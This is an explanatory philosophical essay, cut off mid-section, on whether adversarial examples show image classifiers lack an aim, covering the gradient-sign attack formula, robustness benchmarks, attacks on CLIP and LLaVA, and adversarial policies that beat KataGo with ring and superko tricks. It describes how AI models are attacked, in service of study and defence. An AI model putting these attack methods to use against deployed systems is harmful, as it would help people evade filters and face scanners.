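# Does the adversarial fragility of image classifiers show that they have no aim?

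## What are adversarial examples, and what could a classifier's aim be?

An image classifier is a trained function that takes an image and returns a label, such as "panda" or "container ship", usually with a probability for each possible label. Good classifiers label most ordinary photographs correctly. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too faint for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had previously labelled correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Engineers worry about adversarial examples because somebody might use one to get past a filter or a face scanner. They also bear on whether the classifier was pursuing an objective when it labelled the unaltered picture correctly, and if so, which one.

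### From pixels to labels

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. A classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored constants, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The last layer produces one score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With three labels and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

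The weights start out random, and training adjusts them using a sample of images with their correct labels and a loss, which is a number for how bad an output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.4 for a probability of 0.67, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and zero only for a probability of 1. The training program computes the average loss on a batch of images and then the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch.

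The average covers only the pictures in the sample, so it has no term for any other picture, however close it is to one of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in passing, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that standard training does not require the resulting function to resist attack, so anyone who wants resistance has to build it into the training procedure.

### What counts as an adversarial example

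Definitions of "adversarial example" vary. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) include any input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning system err, and this broad definition is worth keeping. It allows for changes that people can see. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally may crop the picture, or film a television screen, to get past copy-detection software. Viewers notice the difference but don't mind. Most research has dealt with small changes to pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. Those are the puzzling cases, because a person would give both versions the same label.

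Fooling images show nothing in particular, but classifiers still label them confidently. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and 98.35% of the time it assigned some digit a probability above 50%. Because these "rubbish" inputs have no correct label, KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* distinguishes them from adversarial examples made from real pictures.

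Researchers define "small" by setting a perturbation size, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. On the 0 to 255 scale, a perturbation size of 8, which papers write as 8/255, lets each value move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the distance from black to white. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change every value in the picture by the full ε at once.

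### The gradient-sign attack

An attacker can break a classifier with the same calculation that trains it. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." In training, the pictures stay fixed and the gradient shows how the loss changes with the weights. An attacker who has the weights can instead hold them fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel value.

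Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. The term $\nabla_x J$ lists, value by value, how fast the loss rises as that pixel value rises. The sign function throws away the amounts and keeps only the directions, plus one or minus one. Every pixel value therefore goes up by ε or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$ subtracts instead, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

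$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

This lowers the loss for $t$ and so raises the probability the classifier assigns to it. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and trimming the result back to within ε of the original picture.

A demonstration from 2014 became the standard illustration of adversarial examples. GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a single gradient-sign step, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the images. The loss on the correct answer rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96, since "panda" now had a probability of at most 0.7%. The step changed pixel brightness by about one level out of 255. The attack worked on the finer-grained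 numbers that the network takes as input, and KDnuggets notes that the change is too small to alter the ordinary 8-bit version of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it irrational for a classifier to respond to differences that the camera's file format would discard.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation starts from a linear classifier, which is simple enough to work through with arithmetic. Suppose a linear classifier with two labels multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and returns "panda" if the total is positive and "gibbon" if it is negative. The picture has 10,000 greyscale pixels with values from 0 to 1. Every weight has magnitude 0.01, and half are positive and half negative, so a uniform grey picture scores zero. If a photograph of a panda scores 0.5, its margin is 0.5, which is how far the score has to fall before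 the label changes.

An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, which is about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, raising the pixels with negative weights and lowering those with positive weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so ten thousand of them lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5. The classifier now labels the panda a gibbon. Changing each pixel by half as much would have brought the score to the boundary.

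If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each pixel's change, the changes are exactly as large as before, but their contributions to the score have mixed signs and nearly cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the score moves by about 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. Using up the margin would take a shift fifty times as large, which random noise never produces in practice, so the noise doesn't change the picture's classification as the attack does.

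In general, for $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the worst-case change moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, and random signs move it by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 in the example and 388 for a colour picture with 150,528 values. Ordinary photographs contain plenty of noise from sensors and compression, but almost none of it points along the weights, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to how fragile a classifier is.

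If the pixels of the panda picture differ from mid-grey by 0.25 on average, a pattern with the same contrast that matched the weights perfectly would score 25. The photograph scores 0.5, so only about 2% of its contrast counts toward the score. The attacker's pattern is 25 times fainter, but it outweighs the photograph because all of its contrast counts.

Linear classifiers behave like this in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It erred on 1.6% of the digits, and on 99% of them after a gradient-sign attack with a perturbation size of about 64. People can still read the altered digits easily, because the originals are nearly pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks fail for the same reason, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. In support of this, the same one-step attack,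 which would be exact only for a linear model, made a deep network err on 89.4% of digits. Training that network on attacked digits reduced its error on them to 17.9%. As the arithmetic above predicts, training it on digits with random noise of the same size helped far less, leaving the error at 86.2%.

The linear account does not explain everything. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that adding random noise to an attacked picture restores much of the accuracy of an undefended model. A linear classifier would not recover this way, because the noise would change the score of −0.5 by only about a hundredth and leave the label wrong. Real networks evidently have some curvature that the attack exploits, and the noise undoes much of the attack's effect. A rival explanation is that the attack alters non-robust features,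 which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for transfer, the tendency of an example made against one system to mislead another. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and tested the pictures that fooled it on a shallow, linear classifier. When that classifier also erred, it gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. They attributed this to classifiers ending up with similar weights when they learn the same task from similar data. Because of transfer, an attacker can build a picture against a classifier of their own and use it on a system whose weights are secret. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) extends transfer to people who see the picture only briefly.

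### How robust are classifiers now?

The standard defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the program searches for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{average over the sample of} \; \max_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

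Researchers report two kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack has searched for the most damaging perturbation within a given size. The usual attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the figures for 186 defended classifiers on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, with those for the best undefended ones. The table gives the most robust entry for each set of test images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures with 10 and 100 possible labels, and ImageNet contains photographs with 1,000.

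| Test images | Perturbation size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best undefended classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

A defended classifier now withstands the attack on about three in five ImageNet photographs, but it makes more errors on ordinary ones. Progress has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) claimed a record of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, about 1.5 percentage points below the present leader, and the newest entry that Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024. However, the leaderboard may understate what is possible on ImageNet, because 29 of its 30 ImageNet classifiers used no additional training data.

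Adversarial attacks can cost undefended models most of their accuracy. CLIP is a model trained on pictures with captions, and many larger systems use it to process images. Its accuracy falls from 62.03% to 0.05% at a perturbation size of 1, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). Multimodal models, which take both text and images, are also vulnerable. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that pairs CLIP with a language model. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, fell from 75.46% to 28.40% at a perturbation size of 4, and to zero under a stronger attack at 8. Their best defended version answered 49.4% of questions correctly on clean pictures, averaged over four such sets, and 30.2% under the stronger attack. These attacks require the model's weights, so the results do not apply directly to large commercial systems whose weights are secret.

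Robust accuracy is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. In his talk, Carlini ran a published defence whose accuracy rose under its authors' own attack, when an attack should lower it. He reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

A classifier can also score well and still categorize images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four classifiers with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% on ImageNet and generated images on which pairs of them disagreed. People mostly agreed with one another about those images, but each classifier predicted their choices about as well as a coin flip on the images generated to make it disagree with another classifier.

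### Four things called a classifier's aim

When people say that a classifier "is trying to" recognise pandas or "only wants to" minimise its loss, they may mean any of four things.

One possible aim is the **designer's purpose**, which is what the people who built the classifier want it to do. Carlini describes this purpose in his own field as classifying the image correctly according to its original label. By that standard, the classifier clearly fails on the panda picture. But this purpose belongs to the designers, and we don't infer that the classifier has an aim of its own from it, just as we don't for a hammer.

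The **training objective** is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, here the average cross-entropy loss on the sample. It differs from the designer's purpose. The altered panda was not in the sample, so misclassifying it leaves the average loss unchanged. Adversarial training would count this mistake, because its loss also covers images close to each picture in the sample, yet the designers may well have had the same purpose in both cases. The training objective is also a fact about the classifier's past. It shaped the weights, but a finished classifier can label pictures without computing a loss.

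A system's **behavioural objective** is the one whose ascription best predicts its behaviour, whether or not the system represents it. For example, we can predict a young sunflower's movements by supposing that it aims to face the sun, without believing that the plant represents this aim. Several objectives may predict a classifier's behaviour equally well. Suppose one observer assumes that a classifier names the animal in the picture, and another that it names the texture of the fur. Pandas in ordinary photographs have panda fur, so the two observers will make the same predictions about those photographs. Rival ascriptions like these make different predictions on unusual inputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the worry that designers think they have trained a machine to recognise birds, when it has learned some "squiggly alien set" of images that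 leaves out many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds. Researchers have proposed formal tests for ascribing objectives.

Finally, a system may have a **represented objective**, something inside it that encodes what it is to achieve and guides what it does. A chess program fairly clearly has one, since it stores a formula for rating positions and compares moves by the ratings they lead to. A route planner stores a destination. An ordinary image classifier computes a score for each label in a single pass from the pixels, then stops. The program around it returns the label with the highest score, which could be called a choice. It is open to dispute whether those scores amount to an objective as the chess program's ratings do. Seeing a panda labelled "gibbon" does not settle the question, because that would require examining how the classifier works internally.

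From here on, "aim" without a qualifier means what a system's own workings direct its behaviour towards. A behavioural objective is evidence of an aim, and a represented objective would be an aim in the fullest sense. The designer's purpose is the designer's aim rather than the classifier's, and the training objective helps cause whatever aim the classifier has.

### Three readings of a failure

With those senses apart, the mislabelled panda admits of three readings.

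Adversarial fragility may show that the classifier has no aim. On this view, training fitted a function to a sample. The function returns the right labels near the sample, much as a curve drawn through measured points runs close to them, and elsewhere it returns whatever the arithmetic yields. A mislabelled adversarial example is then a failure of the designers' plan, since the classifier had no aim of its own to fail at.

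The classifier may have **an aim that it pursues badly**. On this reading, it is directed at the label that a person would give and does well enough on most images, but someone can find a rare disturbance that makes it fail. The attack then shows that the classifier's competence is limited without showing that it lacks the aim.

The classifier may instead have **a different aim** from ours and pursue it well. On this view, it responds to patterns that were correlated with the label "gibbon" in the training images, most of them invisible to people. The attacker added those patterns to the picture of the panda, and the classifier detected them, as it does in pictures of gibbons.

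The wrong label is consistent with all three readings, and so is much of what people have written about it. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts", which someone could accept whether they think the classifiers have no aim or a different one. Better evidence would come from testing systems that undoubtedly have an aim, including people, with the same kind of attack, and from any pattern in the wrong labels. The rest of the text tests the three readings against this kind of evidence.

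## How does the argument from fragility to the absence of an aim run?

The argument starts from the expectation that anyone with an aim will keep pursuing it when circumstances change. A woman walking to the station takes another street when roadworks block her usual one. If a leaf on the pavement were enough to send her to the airport instead, we would doubt that she had been heading for the station at all. A change of pixels that nobody can see can switch a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon", so it is natural to doubt that the classifier has an aim.

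### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. **Persistence:** If a system has an aim, it keeps to that aim under disturbance.
2. **Fragility:** A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier return any label that an attacker chooses.
3. So the classifier does not keep to any label under disturbance, not even the correct one.
4. So the classifier has no aim.

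Because the attacker can choose the label, getting "gibbon", "ostrich" or "rifle" at will, no single label looks like the classifier's aim. If every attack on every picture produced "gibbon" instead, we might suspect that the classifier was directed at that label.

Even so, line 4 does not follow from line 3, because a classifier could have an aim other than returning a particular label. A system that aimed to report the strongest pattern in a picture, for example, would also change its answer if someone made a different pattern the strongest. At most, it follows that the classifier does not aim at the label a person would give, and even that follows only if the attacker's change is one of the disturbances that Persistence covers.

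The wording above is a reconstruction. The closest published argument, in Bishop's *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (2020), is about understanding. Bishop describes the adversarial pictures of 2013, a 3D-printed toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from every viewpoint tested, and attacks that alter a single pixel. He argues that people still see a turtle because they understand what turtles are and can therefore ignore incidental details. He concludes that the engineers had not proved that their networks understood pictures in any human-like way. His stronger claim, that computers cannot understand anything, rests on separate arguments, including John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese.

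Bishop's conclusion would show that the classifier has no aim only with the further premise that a system must understand what turtles are to aim at labelling them. That premise seems too demanding, since a homing torpedo steers towards a ship without understanding anything about ships.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, considers a related but looser argument, that machine-learning systems offer only a "facsimile of intelligence" because attacks succeed against every kind of them. The paper describes this as plausible at first sight but expresses deep uncertainty, partly because people may have adversarial examples too, which would be harder to find. The argument concerns how intelligent the systems are, and a rather stupid system can still have an aim.

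### Purpose as persistence

The link between persistence and purpose goes back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which calls an object's behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun does not either, because a person can fire it at a target or at random.

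The torpedo steers by negative feedback. Signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, and the mechanism uses that error to correct the course. If a current pushes the torpedo sideways, it steers back toward the target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues set no range of disturbances that a purposeful system has to overcome, and their own examples include systems that fail. One is a machine that follows a moving light. If it overshoots when the light moves, the error signal swings it back too far the other way, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When the patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills, but he is still trying to drink.

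Over the next two decades, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed similar accounts, in which a system is directed towards a goal relative to some range of circumstances. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* gives a recent account of this kind and makes the range part of the definition. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad set, the "basin of attraction", to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way.

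His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It keeps a current guess $x$ and repeatedly replaces it:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

A program can find the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero at that value. A starting guess of 1 becomes 1.004 after one step and gradually rises to 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 3 halfway through, the next step lowers it to 2.916, and the program eventually returns to the same answer. Most programs would crash or return a wrong result after such an interruption.

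This does not hold for every number the computer can store, though Flint takes it to. If the intruder writes −1, the program settles on −1.41421. If the intruder writes 30, the next guesses are about −78 and 1,800, and they keep growing in size until the program breaks down. With this step size, the program does recover from positive values up to about 15, so it still seems right to say that it is directed at the square root of two, within limits.

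Flint himself says that every basin has an edge, and that a system need not be robust in every respect. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever somebody puts it, but not if somebody reshapes it into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system withstand far more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over barriers that would otherwise stop it. The robot also adds new weaknesses. Changing a single bit in a critical part of its memory can leave the robot inert, and Flint points out that the valley with the robot has more microscopic ways to fail than the valley without it. On his account, a system can have a goal and still be fragile in some respects, and a more sophisticated system may be more fragile in those respects.

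The accounts behind Persistence also create a problem for the argument, because they can be applied to an image classifier without any adversarial examples. Flint lists a network that identifies faces in a single pass as an AI system but not an optimizing system. An ordinary image classifier also works in a single pass, so it has no later step in which to correct anything. The closest parallel in Rosenblueth and colleagues' account might be a snake striking at a frog, too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. They count the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also say that all purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal at some time. The classifier gets its only signal, the picture, before it computes anything.

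However we settle that case, we would reach the same verdict about a classifier that no attack could fool. Training comes closer to what these accounts describe, because if an engineer changed some weights halfway through, the later steps would tend to bring the loss down again. Fragility matters to the argument only if we read "keeps to its aim" more loosely, as "still gives the right answer when somebody disturbs the picture". We grant that looser reading in the rest of the discussion.

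### Go programs that lose to bad players

If Persistence covers every disturbance, any system that clearly has an aim but fails under some disturbance is a counterexample. Programs that play the board game Go are good candidates. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory.

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore continuations and pick a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions explored per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo has a represented objective in the same sense as the chess program,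 because it computes its chance of winning and uses it to compare moves.

There were two reasons to expect such a program to be hard to exploit. As the FAR.AI essay points out, Go programs are built mainly to withstand an opponent, and search would play perfectly with unlimited time.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

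The first adversary won on something close to a technicality. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, and then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games after that change, so they trained a new one.

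The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers.

The program that beat KataGo is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. In a typical loss to it, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the program's method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even when he gave the bot nine extra stones at the start.

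KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The adversary's win rate fell sharply, but after further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they alternately retrained KataGo and the adversary over nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives results from both teams.

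| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, against a new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
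| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection when the programs searched more. The fresh adversary in the nine-round experiment won only 4% of games once KataGo used 4,096 visits. FAR.AI's post *Beyond the Board* reports that the new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, but only 27% at 65,536. But every defended program lost most of its games to some newly trained adversary at one of the search levels tested. Training the fresh adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat.

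Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people find them all easy to deal with. The "gift" attack instead gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, stops it from capturing back.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer attributed both weaknesses to the positions that came up in training. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets too little training on them, and what it learns about other large groups does not carry over. The superko rule almost never affects the value of a position, and switching the rule does not change the network's predictions in the "gift" positions. As with the classifier, training shaped the network on the cases it covered and left it unreliable on some others.

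KataGo seems to have kept its aim of winning throughout these defeats. It still searched for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, but the estimates were wrong. It also lost less often when it searched more, as we would expect if the search was directed at winning. So a system can have an aim and still fail nearly every time against an opponent who knows its weaknesses.

Someone could save Persistence by denying that KataGo aims at winning, but "has an aim" would then come close to meaning "cannot be exploited". The conclusion that classifiers have no aim would add little to the fact that attackers can fool them.

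A better reply is that the ring attack takes a whole game, so it is not a small disturbance like the invisible change that made the classifier label a panda a gibbon. Wang and colleagues discuss another team's experiment that is closer to the image case. Adding two chosen moves to a position could make KataGo play badly when its search used fewer than 50 visits, although the moves barely changed its estimated chance of winning when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the record of moves implies that KataGo had just chosen to play badly. The result also concerns KataGo with very little search. So the Go experiments refute Persistence if it covers every disturbance, but they don't settle whether a system with an aim must withstand small ones.

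### A function that always answers "cat"

Robustness is also possible without an aim. Suppose a function returns "cat" for every image. No change to an image, however large, alters its output. On a test set with ten equally common labels, one of them "cat", its accuracy is 10% both on clean images and under the strongest possible attack. An attack can bring an undefended classifier's accuracy close to zero, so the function that always returns "cat" would have higher robust accuracy.

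This is consistent with Persistence, the claim that a system with an aim persists, because that claim leaves open what else persists. But it does block the converse inference, from a rise in robust accuracy to the presence of an aim. Flint discusses a similar case, in which a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does not count as part of an optimizing system, because water that has escaped does not tend to return. Likewise, nothing brings the constant function to "cat" from any other answer. A classifier that aimed at correct labels would have to change its answer when the animal changed and keep it when only the lighting or the noise changed.

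Any system that gives every picture a definite label, and doesn't give them all the same one, must change its label under some tiny change to some picture. If a classifier labels one photograph "panda" and another "gibbon", both 224 by 224 pixels, we can turn the first into the second by changing one colour value in one pixel by one brightness level at a time. This takes at most 150,528 × 255 steps, about 38 million. The label must change at some step, and the pictures before and after that step differ by only one level in one colour of one pixel.

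So if Persistence demanded stability under tiny changes everywhere, no useful classifier could meet it, whatever its aim. Adversarial examples are surprising because a tiny change can alter the label of a clear, ordinary photograph of a panda, when we would have expected this only with ambiguous pictures. A defender of the argument has to say how large a change to an ordinary photograph must leave the label the same if the classifier has an aim, and in what units to measure that change.

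### Which disturbances count, and which are small?

Weakening persistence from "every disturbance" to "most disturbances" makes it much more plausible but doesn't help the argument, because it then fits classifiers along with the torpedo, the square-root program and KataGo. In the linear example, fewer than one random pattern in 10<sup>540</sup> flips the panda's label, and real networks also withstand random noise far better than an attack of the same size.

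We can put this more exactly. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over disturbances, which gives how likely each one is, and let

$$p_D = \Pr_{\delta \sim D}\big[\text{the system still gets it right after disturbance } \delta\big].$$

For a good classifier on pictures that it labels correctly, $p_D$ is close to 1 if $D$ consists of faint random noise, but can be close to 0 if $D$ puts all its weight on the most damaging change. A claim such as "it persists under disturbance" is therefore incomplete without a choice of $D$.

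Which disturbances count depends on where the system is used. For a program that sorts holiday photographs, the usual disturbances are noise and compression. A filter that people are trying to evade may face little except attacks. But moving a classifier from one job to the other doesn't change its weights, so it can hardly gain or lose an aim of its own that way.

The conclusion therefore seems to follow only because "under disturbance" can change meaning between the premises. If it means under every disturbance, Persistence is false, as KataGo shows. If it means under most disturbances, Persistence may well be true, but Fragility does not conflict with it, because Fragility concerns changes that an attacker has chosen.

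Perhaps, as the example of the leaf on the pavement suggests, a system with an aim can fail under large disturbances but has to withstand nearly all small ones, including attacks. This claim depends on how we measure size. The perturbation size ε is convenient, but it doesn't measure anything that obviously matters to an aim. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel may change the values along a sharp edge by 200 levels. Measured by ε, that disturbance is 200 times the size of the panda attack, although a person would scarcely notice it.

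Physical size is no better a measure of a disturbance. The robot with the altered bit had a real goal, and the change that disabled it was about as small as a change to a computer can be. We could instead measure a disturbance by its effect on the system's own workings. The panda attack is not small by that standard, since in the linear example its effect outweighed that of everything in the photograph.

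Go has no obvious equivalent of ε, so Tseng and colleagues had to find other ways to measure how exploitable a program is. They asked whether an opponent could make the program commit losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computing it took to train a successful adversary, and whether extra search could overcome the weakness. These measures are sensible, but KataGo does poorly on the first two and still aims at winning.

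Adversarial examples get much of their force from the fact that people cannot see the change, but a change that is invisible to us can be obvious to the system it affects. A dog heading for its bowl may turn round at a whistle too high for its owner to hear, and the owner would be wrong to conclude that the dog had not been after its food. When an invisible change makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, it shows that the classifier is sensitive to something we are not. Whether people are also swayed by changes that ought not to matter is a question for experiment.

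### Fragility as evidence

As a proof, then, the argument fails. It might still give us some reason to doubt that the classifier has an aim, as a wet pavement gives some reason to think it has rained without proving it. Fragility counts against an aim only if it is likelier in a system without one. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

$$\frac{P(\text{no aim} \mid \text{fragile})}{P(\text{aim} \mid \text{fragile})} = \frac{P(\text{no aim})}{P(\text{aim})} \times \frac{P(\text{fragile} \mid \text{no aim})}{P(\text{fragile} \mid \text{aim})}$$

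The odds that the classifier has no aim, given that it is fragile, equal the odds we would have given before hearing of adversarial examples, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the fragility if the classifier has no aim, divided by its probability if the classifier has one.

The numbers in this example are invented, and "aim" means the aim of giving the label a person would give. Suppose an accurate classifier is equally likely to have or lack this aim, and that 95% of accurate classifiers without it would be fragile, compared with 80% of those with it. Finding that the classifier is fragile then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, about 1.19, and raises the probability that it lacks the aim from 50% to 54%. Someone who believed Persistence in its strict form might replace the 80% with 5%. The ratio would then be 19, and the probability would rise to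 95%.

So the disagreement depends on how often systems with an aim are fragile, and the Go experiments provide some evidence about that. Every program in the table aimed at winning, as far as anyone can tell, and every one lost often to some adversary. FAR.AI went further in its 2023 essay, writing that it knew of no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. If we judge by trained networks in general, 80% looks much closer to the truth than 5%, and it may be too low. But losing a game of Go to a specially trained opponent is a different kind of fragility from mislabelling a picture after an invisible change, and someone who thinks the difference important can reasonably choose a lower figure.

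What we already know about how classifiers work lowers the ratio further. If nearly linear parts, a great many pixels and a training sample without attacked pictures explain the fragility, we should expect it in any classifier built that way, with or without an aim. In symbols, writing $C$ for the way the classifier was built and trained,

$$P(\text{fragile} \mid \text{no aim}, C) \approx P(\text{fragile} \mid \text{aim}, C),$$

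and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who knows $C$ then learns almost nothing about the classifier's aim from hearing that it is fragile.

The argument also requires comparing accurate classifiers that differ only in whether they have the aim, and nobody has a sample of those to count. Clocks, stones and the function that always answers "cat" have no aim either, but no faint pattern of pixels affects them. Compared with these, a classifier's fragility may even look like a sign of an aim, since only a system that responds to fine detail can be fooled by such an attack.

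Other observations could be stronger evidence about whether a system has an aim. KataGo lost less often when it had more time to search, which is easier to explain if its search is directed at winning. An ordinary classifier doesn't search, but any pattern in its wrong labels could serve as evidence instead.

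## Are people fooled by images built to fool classifiers?

People generally aim to name what they are looking at. If small adversarial perturbations mislead people too, the same kind of mistake in a classifier can hardly show that it has no aim. This is hard to test directly, because an attacker needs to know how the answer changes with each pixel, and nobody can compute that for a person. Experimenters instead show people images built to fool networks and check whether the mistakes carry over. These experiments can show that people are fragile but not that they are robust, because people may have weaknesses that the networks lack.

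### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make their perturbations as likely as possible to transfer from networks to people. They built each perturbation against ten networks at once, because one that fools several networks is more likely to fool a network that the attacker has never seen. They also placed a simple model of the retina in front of each network, so that the attack could not rely on detail that people's eyes would lose. The model blurs a picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does when a person looks at the middle. They set the perturbation size at 32 brightness levels, an eighth of the range and far more than the single level that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon. People could see a perturbation that strong, but Elsayed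 and colleagues judged it too weak to change what somebody with plenty of time would call the picture.

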